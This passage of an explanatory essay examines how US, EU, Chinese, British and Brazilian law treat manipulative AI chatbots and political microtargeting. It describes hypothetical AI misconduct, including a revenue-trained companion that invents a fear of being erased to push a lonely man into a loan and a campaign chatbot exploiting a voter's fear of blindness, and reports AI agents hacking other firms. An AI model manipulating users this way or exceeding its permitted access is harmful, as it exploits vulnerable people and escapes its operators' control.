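American states have passed narrower laws. Since 2019, California has prohibited passing off a bot as human in order to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law wouldn't have covered the Zurich accounts, which weren't selling anything or seeking votes. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer asks. New York requires AI companions to remind users during long conversations that they aren't human. Almost all users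 must already know this, so the reminder probably serves mainly to interrupt them, though the interruption may be useful.

Fake reviews call for something stronger than a label. Since October 2024, a rule of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has banned reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The ban expressly covers AI-generated fakes. A customer who uses a chatbot to help describe her real experience doesn't break the rule. This distinction seems right, because a review is supposed to report somebody's actual opinion. The fake survivor on Reddit was wrong for the same reason, although nothing was for sale.

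### Where disclosure runs out

A law could require persuasive chatbots to state their aim, and the evidence suggests that this would have far more effect than an AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that someone would have to audit these statements, because a campaign can lie about its purpose. Even an honest campaign may not know enough about its chatbot to write a useful statement. If the chatbot was trained with a reward model to choose whatever shifts opinion most, its written instructions may be only to discuss the bus tax politely. And if an assistant favours the tax because of an accident in its training data, there is no aim to disclose, and perhaps nobody has noticed the slant.

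Disclosure works best when people can act on what they learn. A voter who knows that one-sided figures come from a campaign can look up the costs they leave out, and if she knows she is talking to a machine, she can choose to talk to her neighbour instead. But a notice doesn't give her more time to check forty claims, and it doesn't stop requests that arrive every night.

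## Laws that ban manipulative AI

A ban might work where disclosure fails. The first two prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act cover some manipulative AI, though both are narrow. Point (a) covers manipulative techniques used on anyone, and point (b) covers AI that exploits certain vulnerable groups. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating either one.

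### The conditions of the ban

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how it reads Article 5. They appeared in draft in February 2025 and in final form that July. They bind nobody, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to follow them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a think tank that works on data protection, goes through the guidelines in detail. For point (a) to apply, all of these conditions must hold:

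1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
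5. There is a plausible causal link between the techniques, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The first condition is easy to meet. It covers both the company that builds a chatbot and the campaign or shop that uses it, and each is responsible for its own part.

The guidelines define the techniques because the Act doesn't. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, as when a video flashes words too briefly for viewers to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. This definition is slightly wider than the one by El-Sayed and colleagues, and it clearly covers an appeal to loneliness.

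*Recital 29*, an explanatory note to the Act, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The fourteen nightly requests could count as such a technique if a court accepted that a tired person can't resist them. The EU has therefore not adopted the view that all manipulation is hidden influence.

"Material distortion" comes from EU consumer law, where a practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision, and nobody has to prove that it changed a particular person's. The AI Act takes a similar approach, although a minor influence doesn't count. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, from Denmark's digital regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, splits material distortion into three separate conditions. This is sensible, because a message can impair someone's judgement without changing their decision.

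The average consumer is a poor standard for judging a chatbot that adapts to each person, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. If a model manipulates only its most susceptible users, as some did in the training experiments, a regulator who tests it on average people will miss the manipulation.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Effects that build up over time also count, which matters for an AI companion that someone talks to every day.

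### Why no one has to intend it

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper, techniques can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human intends to deceive. It is enough that the AI system uses them. The third condition also covers distortion that is only an effect of the system. The final text added this to the Commission's original proposal, which covered only systems meant to distort behaviour.

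This solves a problem that several of the philosophical definitions could not. A campaign that told its chatbot only to win votes can't escape the ban by showing that the chatbot found the appeal to loneliness by trial and error. The company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken proper steps to prevent it. In practice, then, the outcome depends on whether the company was careful enough, which is close to Klenk's idea that indifference makes influence manipulative.

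The guidelines also make an exception for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident, if the provider has warned users about them. This is reasonable for an assistant that gets a bus timetable wrong. It is less clear that the exception should protect a campaign that prompts a model to supply facts and evidence because this persuades people, knowing that it also makes models less accurate, since the resulting errors are predictable.

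### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that the system gives accurate information and explains its objectives and how it works. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the test as transparency and respect for individual autonomy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines treat personalised advertising as manipulative only if it uses techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities.

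On this account, the bus campaign may send our voter accurate figures and the story about the hospital cleaner, and its chatbot may be as moving as the campaign likes. But explaining the chatbot's objectives would probably make it less persuasive, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests, so campaigns have a reason to explain as little as they can.

Failing to explain its objective doesn't by itself make a chatbot illegal, because the harm condition must also be met. For example, under the guidelines, a music service may detect listeners' moods and recommend songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing material, because this is unlikely to cause significant harm. Article 5 therefore permits a wide range of influence that may be manipulative.

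"Respect for autonomy" also mostly restates the philosophical question. If lawful persuasion is persuasion that respects autonomy, a regulator judging whether one-sided figures are lawful still has to decide whether they respect our voter's autonomy. The requirement to explain the system's objectives is more useful because someone can check whether it has been met.

### Influence on values and opinions

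The guidelines extend the ban to influence on how people form values and opinions in their discussion of subliminal techniques. This is the closest EU law comes to protecting evaluations as such. The guidelines suggest that the extended ban could cover unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

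The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is probably hard to apply to gradual changes in a person's values. Article 5 requires that the manipulation cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Suppose a companion app gradually teaches a user to value her friends less. She may hold that new value for years before acting on it, and until then it is hard to identify a decision that the app distorted. If she later stops answering her friends' calls, there is a decision and possibly psychological harm, but an investigator would have to trace both back through years of conversation.

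### Which vulnerabilities count

Point (b) has the same conditions about market or use, distortion and harm, but instead of a manipulative technique, it requires the system to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines interpret "vulnerability" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical susceptibility, but it must result from one of those causes. Their examples include a toy that sets children increasingly risky challenges, a therapeutic chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with cognitive disabilities, and software that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes.

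The list in point (b) does not include loneliness, grief, heartbreak or a gambling habit. Exploiting them may still fall under point (a), which covers psychological vulnerabilities of any kind. Where both points might apply, the choice under the guidelines depends on the main feature of the case. Point (b) governs if the system specifically targets one of the listed groups.

### A lonely man and a loan

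Suppose a 45-year-old man whose marriage has ended talks to a companion app every evening. The company trained the companion to maximise revenue, including commission from a lender. One night, the companion tells him it is afraid the company will erase it, and that a lifetime subscription would keep them together. It then helps him apply for a €6,000 loan at 30% interest, and he signs.

The company has put the system on the market. The companion exploits the user's loneliness, and its story about being frightened is probably also deceptive. He had not planned to borrow, so there is a good case that the companion distorted his decision. An investigator could strengthen that case by testing an otherwise identical companion that was not trained to raise revenue, and comparing how many similar users take out loans with each version.

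The harm is financial, will last for years and can't easily be reversed, so it is probably significant for someone on an ordinary income. A €10 monthly subscription obtained in the same way might not be significant harm, though under the guidelines the number of people who bought one would also matter. The transcript should show the causal link unusually clearly, because it records what the companion said just before he applied.

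Unless the company took proper steps to prevent such tactics, it can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the companion to frighten him. A notice saying that the company earns commission is a better defence, but he may know about the commission and still be unable to resist a friend who says she is about to disappear.

Point (b) is less likely to apply, because his loneliness comes from a divorce rather than from his age or a disability, and a divorce isn't obviously a social or economic situation. If he were 80, or already deep in debt, the case would closely resemble the Commission's own examples.

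### A voter and her fears

Suppose the bus campaign's chatbot infers from our voter's old chats that she is afraid of going blind, as her mother did. Every evening it tells her, truthfully, how people who can no longer drive get stuck at home in towns without buses, but it never mentions why it chose this subject. She had meant to vote no but votes yes.

Most of Article 5's conditions seem to be met much as they were for the loan, but harm is harder to establish. The campaign uses an AI system that exploits a voter's psychological vulnerability without telling her. If she would otherwise have voted no, the system has changed her decision, and Article 5 covers more than financial decisions.

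It is difficult to say what harm she has suffered. Her share of the tax is small, and it funds a bus service she may need one day. Several evenings of dread might amount to psychological harm if they affected her health, but mere worry probably wouldn't. Article 5 requires significant harm in addition to an impaired decision. This counts against treating the campaign's interference with her autonomy as the harm, as Susser and colleagues would, because the harm requirement would be redundant if the impairment were itself enough.

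The ban also covers harm to other people, which might include the residents who lost the vote and must now pay a tax they opposed. But a court would be reluctant to call a lawful tax an injury, since people who lose a fair vote pay such taxes too. The residents' real loss is that the vote was unfair. That is serious, but it isn't clearly a physical, psychological or financial harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly, in the sense used by data protection law, without causing significant harm.

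Slight harms to many people might meet Article 5's threshold if they are counted together. *Forbudt brug af AI*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page Danish guide to point (b), accepts that harm can be serious either for one person or because it affects many. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines more strictly, as requiring that effects on individuals always be material and significant. If that reading is right, slight harms to ten thousand voters would not meet the threshold, even when added together.

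Even on the generous reading, an investigator would have to show that the chatbot probably changed enough votes to matter. This would be difficult because the ballot is secret and the effects that researchers have measured outside the laboratory are small or unknown. A campaign that lied about the date of the vote would be easier to pursue, because people who turned up a day late would have lost their chance to vote. A campaign is less likely to fall under this ban the more it relies on true statements and on fears it has inferred that voters have.

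### What other EU laws add

Some older EU laws have lower thresholds, but each covers only some cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading or pressuring consumers in ways likely to distort their decisions, with extra protection for groups such as children and elderly people. It doesn't require significant harm, but it covers only "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy or borrow, so it could help the man with the loan but not our voter.

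Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The ban excludes practices that the consumer directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers. It also applies only to online platforms, which may not include a company's own chatbot.

The GDPR requires anyone who uses personal data to do so fairly, which rules out uses that are misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably harmful to the person. European data protection authorities have applied this rule to manipulative design, and in 2023 found that TikTok had nudged children towards settings that made their accounts public. TikTok is challenging the decision in court. The European Data Protection Board, in which these authorities work together, had already warned in 2019 that campaigns could profile voters' moods and personalities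 to find ways to influence them.

Data protection law is therefore the more promising way to take action against the bus campaign. Our voter presumably wrote about her mother's blindness without expecting a campaign to use it against her. An authority could object to that use of her data without proving that it changed her vote or harmed her. The case would be weaker if the campaign had guessed her fears from the current conversation alone, though her answers would still be personal data.

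| Law | What it protects | Is significant harm required? | The loan | The vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Any decision by anyone | Yes | Probably prohibited | Hard to reach |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers' transactional decisions | No | Probably prohibited | Not covered |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Users of online platforms, where other laws leave a gap | No | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
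| GDPR | People whose data someone uses | No | Possible breach | Probable breach |

The verdicts in the last two columns are inferences, since no court has decided a case like either of these. The EU's separate rules on political advertising deal with targeting more directly.

### Is the threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves most consumer chatbots and customer-service assistants with minimal obligations. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, adds that the Act's drafters did not have people's relationships with conversational AI in mind. An AI companion may make someone steadily more dependent without ever causing a single distorted decision that an investigator can identify.

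Another complaint is that the wording is vague, which affects honest companies too. "Appreciably", "materially" and "significant" are all matters of degree. A firm that makes a persuasive app to help people stop smoking can't be sure in advance where lawful persuasion ends, and a mistake could cost it 7% of its turnover.

Defenders of the threshold can point to the same fines. Article 5 is a complete ban that applies even if a system is labelled or passes a safety test, so it makes sense to reserve it for grave cases. A broader ban might also prohibit useful applications, as Bengio and colleagues feared. The terms are partly familiar too, because courts have been interpreting "material distortion" in consumer cases for two decades. Laws with lower thresholds can deal with milder manipulation.

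This defence of the harm condition works well for commercial cases, where consumer law covers much of what Article 5 leaves out. It is much weaker for politics, because no general EU law protects a voter's decision the way the consumer directive protects a borrower's. A campaign that satisfies data protection and advertising rules could therefore manipulate people quite freely.

Lawmakers can write a clearer ban when they know exactly what they object to. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. That ban depends on the content and on consent, so nobody has to prove that the image distorted a decision or caused significant harm. A similar ban on using people's private conversations to find their fears would avoid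 most of the difficulties in our voter's case, though it would not address manipulation that needs no personal data.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone for manipulation under Article 5. Each member state enforces the bans through its own regulators. A Danish regulator announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). That regulator also enforces other bans in Article 5, including the one on reading employees' emotions at work, so the telemarketing inspections may not have been about manipulating customers.

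The best-known investigation under the AI Act concerns hacking, not manipulation. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

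Authorities have had more success with data protection law. Italy fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million under the GDPR, partly over inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Showing that an app let children in is easier than showing that it distorted an adult's decisions, so regulators with limited staff will probably keep choosing the easier case.

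### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply a year after the Act enters into force.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles that of the Digital Services Act, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new rule would close a gap in the older one by binding every trader with an online interface. The proposal also contains a blacklist of manipulative designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. The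 Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would broaden the legal definition of vulnerability, which would benefit a lonely borrower. Current law refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could include a painful divorce. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that anyone can become vulnerable. They also note that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Companion chatbot messages that plead with a user not to log off could then break consumer law even if the user buys nothing.

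It is less certain how the ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to conversation. Lawmakers wrote such rules with buttons, menus and countdown timers in mind, but a chatbot with a plain interface can still manipulate people through what it says. The general rules against misleading and aggressive practices would still apply to its statements, but the blacklist may be of little use. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

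The proposal is also weaker in places than the Commission's own impact assessment, which favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The draft bans adverts based on profiling only when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the draft but objects that it leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. The proposal wouldn't help our voter, because a political campaign asking for her vote isn't selling her anything.

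The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would go further for children. It would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would extend this duty to general chatbots. The Act would therefore regulate the relationship itself, whether or not it leads to a particular harmful decision. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time, and how to distinguish engagement from dependency.

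### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that explicitly mention emotional manipulation. The rules cover AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. A final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026, and its wording may differ from the draft's.

The draft banned services from harming users' dignity or mental health through emotional manipulation, and from using "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or getting them addicted. They had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user threatened suicide.

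These rules would easily cover the man with the loan. An investigator would only have to show that the companion used his attachment to get him to make an unreasonable decision. But someone has to decide which decisions are unreasonable, and a regulator that does this can override choices that people would defend on reflection. A lonely man, for example, might spend a lot on a companion and think it money well spent. The same draft banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, which gives the authorities wide power over what a chatbot may say about politics.

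The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, so that providers could step in when someone was in trouble. Detecting dangerous attachment requires monitoring users for signs of it. But a provider that records how lonely each user is has the same information that the bus campaign used on our voter.

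## Limits on political microtargeting

Lawmakers can also protect voters by restricting how campaigns use personal data. Political microtargeting means using this data to choose which voters see which message. The bus campaign might show the cleaner's story only to people who work nights, and promise extra parking at the bus stations only to people who drive. Tailoring may add little persuasive power, but some objections to microtargeting would apply even if it added none.

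### The democratic arguments

A campaign that speaks to each group separately can promise each something different. Suppose drivers in our voter's town see an advert promising that the buses will take no road space from cars, while cyclists see one promising new bus lanes that they can use too. Both groups may vote yes, but the campaign can't keep both promises. Even if the promises were compatible, the council wouldn't know what the town had voted for.

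The other side also can't answer an advert it never sees. If the campaign tells only pensioners that they will travel free, the tax's opponents can't point out that the council's plan doesn't include free travel for them.

Targeting also leaves people out. A campaign that can predict who is undecided and likely to vote has little reason to pay to reach anyone else, so people who seldom vote may hear from nobody. Campaigns did this with paper lists long before AI. Cheaper messages might lead them to contact more people, but as long as delivery costs money, they will spend less on the voters least likely to affect the result.

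People also object to how campaigns learn their political views. A campaign may infer someone's politics from what they read and buy, without asking them. Ballots are secret partly so that nobody can hold people's votes against them, and an accurate enough guess removes some of that protection. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, add that microtargeting treats citizens as objects and oversimplifies political debate. The charge of oversimplification seems odd, since few political messages are simpler than a campaign poster with a face and a slogan.

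Defenders reply that targeting spares people messages they have no use for. A nurse on night shifts may care about the last bus but not about the new route to the airport. Small campaigns may benefit most. A residents' group with €300 can't send a leaflet to every home, but it may be able to reach the people along one route. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) similarly argues that online adverts are a cost-effective way for candidates to reach their audiences and that limits on targeting make adverts less relevant. Meta earns its money from advertising, but a better objection to its argument is that a rich campaign can buy the same tool along with better data.

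These arguments can be reconciled. If the nurse told the campaign that she works nights, nobody would have to infer it. If a public archive held every advert, the tax's opponents could find the promise about free travel and answer it. The EU's regulation relies on both consent and an archive. An archive is much less useful against a chatbot, which can make a different promise in each of ten thousand private conversations.

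### What the EU regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers online and offline adverts in elections and referendums at every level, including local ones, in all member states.

Under the regulation, a message counts as political advertising only if it is normally paid for, produced in-house by an organisation, or part of a wider advertising campaign. It must also either come from a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a referendum campaign, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. The definition excludes official information about how to vote, as well as journalism and personal opinions unless a third party pays for them. The regulation doesn't address whether an advert is true.

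Under the Commission's guidelines, a message that affects an election isn't political advertising unless someone designed it to do that. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, critics still find the definition too broad because it may cover a charity's issue campaign or a company's adverts supporting a social cause.

Each paid advert must carry a label stating that it is political, who sponsors it, which vote it concerns and whether the sponsor or platform used targeting. The label must also lead to a longer notice showing how much the sponsor spent and whether the money came from inside the EU. If the advert was targeted, the notice also shows which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of personal data were used and whether an AI system was involved.

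The rules on data are stricter. A campaign or platform may use personal data to target online political adverts only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Whoever controls the data collected it from the person herself.
2. She has explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting involves no profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions.

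Profiling based on sensitive data is banned even with consent. A service must offer people who refuse consent an equivalent version without political adverts. Nobody may target people they know to be at least a year below voting age. Parties can still write to their members and newsletter subscribers, provided they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message. The same conditions apply when a platform's software uses personal data to decide who sees an advert, even if the sponsor never asked for a particular audience.

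The appeal to loneliness would break these rules, because the voter never agreed to let a campaign use her old chats. Loneliness may not be sensitive data in the legal sense, but her fear of going blind like her mother probably is, since it concerns health. The transport page of the local paper's website could carry an advert for the tax without her consent, as long as nobody used personal data to choose who saw it.

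### Does the regulation reach a chatbot?

How these definitions apply to a chatbot is a matter of interpretation and seems to depend on who runs it. If the bus campaign builds and runs its own, the chatbot's messages probably count as political advertising even though nobody pays for each one, because the European Union definition includes in-house activities. But only the targeting rules apply to in-house work. The campaign would need our voter's explicit consent to use her personal data to target her, but it wouldn't have to label the messages as political advertising.

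It is less clear whether a chatbot open to anyone "targets" a voter when it adapts to what she types. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advert only to a specific person or group, or to exclude them. Each reply goes only to her and draws on what she has written, but she may have started the conversation herself.

If the campaign hires a firm to run the chatbot, the firm is probably providing a political advertising service, and the labelling rules apply too. Charging by the month rather than by the message shouldn't change this, because the regulation's exemption for services that nobody pays to carry a specific message covers only online intermediaries, such as a social network on which a candidate posts for free. Complying would be awkward, though, because online publishers will have to put each political advert in a public archive, and a conversation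 in which our voter describes her mother's blindness shouldn't be made public.

The regulation probably doesn't cover a general assistant that favours a candidate because of its training data. Nobody pays for the slant, no political actor is behind it, and nobody designed it to influence the vote. If the developer had added the slant on purpose, an authority could treat it as in-house political advertising. Even then, only the targeting rules would apply, but a slant that is the same for every user involves no targeting.

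The AI Act may fill part of this gap. It classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Bressanelli and Bernardi report that, as of May 2026, both the Parliament and the national governments wanted those duties to start on 2 December 2027. Because the classification depends on intent, it again excludes systems with an accidental slant.

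### Google and Meta withdraw

Google and Meta both stopped carrying political advertising in the EU, although the regulation doesn't ban it. Google's ban began on 22 September 2025, according to The Irish Times (2025). Meta's took effect on 6 October. Google also removed seven years of EU political adverts from its public archive.

The two companies gave somewhat different reasons. Google said the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to identify such adverts reliably at scale. Meta also complained of legal uncertainty, but its main example was the limits on targeting, which it said would leave it with a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users". In the Labour Party's *Meta political ad ban opens the gates for disinformation* (2025), the Irish MEP Aodhán Ó Ríordáin welcomes the EU's rules and calls Meta's decision "a dark day for democracy".

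Meta's ban affected some advertisers who weren't campaigning for anyone. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it abruptly halted the French magazine XXI's advertising campaigns, because a single flagged advert can freeze a publisher's whole account.

Meanwhile, real political adverts kept appearing on Meta's platforms despite its ban. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam examined about 7,000 Dutch-language adverts that ran on Facebook and Instagram in early 2026, before the local elections in March. Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* reported that more than 500 came from parties or candidates and that many stayed up for almost a week. In September, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported the same problem in Ireland. Meta rejects such adverts once it knows about them.

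The most detailed evidence comes from Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"), which ran five AI-generated videos as 121 paid political adverts over 50 days. Meta kept removing the adverts, but the page's operators reposted the same videos. In 96% of cases, a new copy appeared the day the old one ended or the day after. Meta seems to have treated each advert separately, without noticing that it had already removed the same video.

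Meta still had the best record of the platforms in the study. The Hungarian research institute Political Capital reported 15 adverts to Google that were nearly identical to ones Meta had removed. Google took down none of them and never replied in writing.

The Hungarian state could not step in either. Liberties, a European civil rights group, cites a January 2026 reply in which Hungary's justice ministry confirmed that the country had named no authority to enforce the transparency rules and set no penalties for breaking them. The regulation allows fines of up to 6% of a sponsor's or advertising firm's annual income or turnover, but each member state has to set its own penalties, and there is no minimum.

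### Did the regulation help the AfD?

Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, thinks the withdrawal helped the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). It published *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) just after the September election in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the federal election of February 2025. The AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each spent about five times as much.

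The AfD therefore had the least to lose when the adverts disappeared. Parties now had to rely on unpaid posts, and the platforms' algorithms favour emotional posts, which the AfD is good at. Who Targets Me doesn't claim that this decided the election, but it blames the EU for adding targeting limits to what should have been a transparency law.

In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, a comment published a few days before the vote, Dachwitz (2026) agrees that the AfD benefits but blames the companies. He sees the withdrawal as a calculated move against regulation, since politicians who depend on a platform to reach voters will hesitate to regulate it. He also reports some good effects in three German states, where campaigners had moved money to regional media and cinemas, and public events and posters mattered more again. He would like politicians to focus less on when they can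 advertise on Google and Meta again and more on making social media democratic.

Neither article has evidence that the missing adverts changed any votes. The AfD roughly doubled its share of the vote in February 2025, when its rivals could still advertise and heavily outspent it, so their adverts can't have been much of an obstacle. The spending figures weaken one argument for microtargeting, because established parties paid for most of the online adverts in Germany. They don't show what happened to very small parties, which may have lost more.

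A law limited to transparency might have kept Meta in the market. It is less likely to have kept Google, which objected to the definition of political advertising, because a transparency law also has to define it. Both companies could have tried selling political adverts that used no personal data. These might have been a poor product, but newspapers sold adverts that way for a long time.

### An archive with little in it yet

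The regulation provides for a public archive of online political adverts from across the EU to counter secret promises. The European Commission launched a pilot version on 12 October 2026, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Visitors will be able to read each advert's notice.

For now, publishers can choose whether to submit adverts to the EU repository. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that submission will become mandatory only at the official launch, for which the Commission hasn't set a date. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had expected a gap of at least six months between Meta's exit and a working archive, and the gap has already lasted more than a year.

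The archive will also omit some paid persuasion, because platforms don't have to submit posts by influencers whom a campaign has paid. Liberties wants the Commission to reconsider this. It also wants platforms to record any political advert that appears despite their own bans. That seems a modest request, since otherwise a platform could avoid the archive by banning political adverts and then failing to stop them.

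The commissioner responsible, Michael McGrath, called a meeting in Brussels for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the regulation. According to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), the aims included making the law clearer and compliance easier. Who Targets Me sees little interest in the EU in amending the law, and doubts that Meta and Google would resume political advertising there even if it changed.

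### Other ways to limit targeting

In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions on privacy, recommended a complete ban on political microtargeting, but the EU did not adopt one. A ban might have made little practical difference, because few people are likely to agree to let parties use their data, though it would have protected people who click "agree" without reading.

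A milder approach is to stop campaigns from choosing very narrow audiences. In 2019 Google announced that election advertisers could select people only by age, gender and postcode, and Facebook reportedly considered raising its minimum audience from 100 people to a few thousand. If thousands of people see a promise, opponents will probably hear about it, and a small campaign still doesn't have to pay to reach the whole country. Such limits would do little about chatbots. A local campaign could meet any minimum by inviting every adult in town to talk to its chatbot, which could then tell each of them something different.

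Some countries restrict paid political advertising itself. Britain bans it on television and radio, and France bans paid election advertising online for about six months before a vote. The EU regulation leaves national bans like the French one in place. Such bans are simple to understand and don't require anyone to examine how a campaign chose its audience, but they don't cover messages that nobody pays to place.

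Britain's rules for online campaigning are mostly about transparency. Since November 2023, paid political adverts have had to name whoever is behind them, and so has unpaid material from parties, candidates and some other campaigners. A party's chatbot would probably need such a notice. These rules don't limit targeting, which is left to data protection law.

In 2024, Brazil's electoral court required campaigns to disclose when they use a chatbot to talk to voters, and banned chatbots from posing as the candidate or any other real person. Its rules for the 2026 election also appear to forbid AI providers from letting their systems recommend a candidate, even when a user asks.

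The table compares how these approaches would apply to a campaign's chatbot and to a general assistant that favours a candidate without anyone paying for it. The entries are inferences from the rules.

| Approach | Campaign's own chatbot | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Needs consent to target people; needs labels if a hired firm runs it | Probably not covered |
| Complete ban on microtargeting | Can't use personal data to target people | Covered only if the slant depends on the user's data |
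| Minimum audience size | Easy to get round | Not covered |
| Ban on paid adverts | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| British notice rules | Probably has to name the party | Not covered |
| Brazilian rules | Must disclose AI and can't pose as the candidate | Can't recommend a candidate |

Tests by the Dutch data protection authority show why general assistants deserve attention. Before the general election of October 2025, it tested the voting advice of several chatbots. More than half the time, they put one of the same two parties first, whatever the user's views, and the authority warned people not to rely on them. There was no sign that anyone had planned this pattern, so a law about advertising wouldn't have helped.

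Brazil's newer rule does address such cases, and an official can check compliance by asking an assistant how to vote. But an assistant can comply and still give slanted answers. If our voter asks only whether the buses are worth the money, the answer could favour one side without naming a candidate. The rule also disadvantages someone who has worked out what she cares about and wants to know which candidate agrees with her. An assistant could serve her nearly as well by setting out each candidate's position on those issues, provided it described them all fairly.

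## Free speech limits on regulating AI political messages

An American court would probably strike down a rule like Brazil's against assistants that recommend a candidate. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and judges give political speech the most protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name, but the Supreme Court sided with her in 1995. A law requiring labels on AI-written leaflets about our bus tax would have to be consistent with that ruling.

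### What the First Amendment protects

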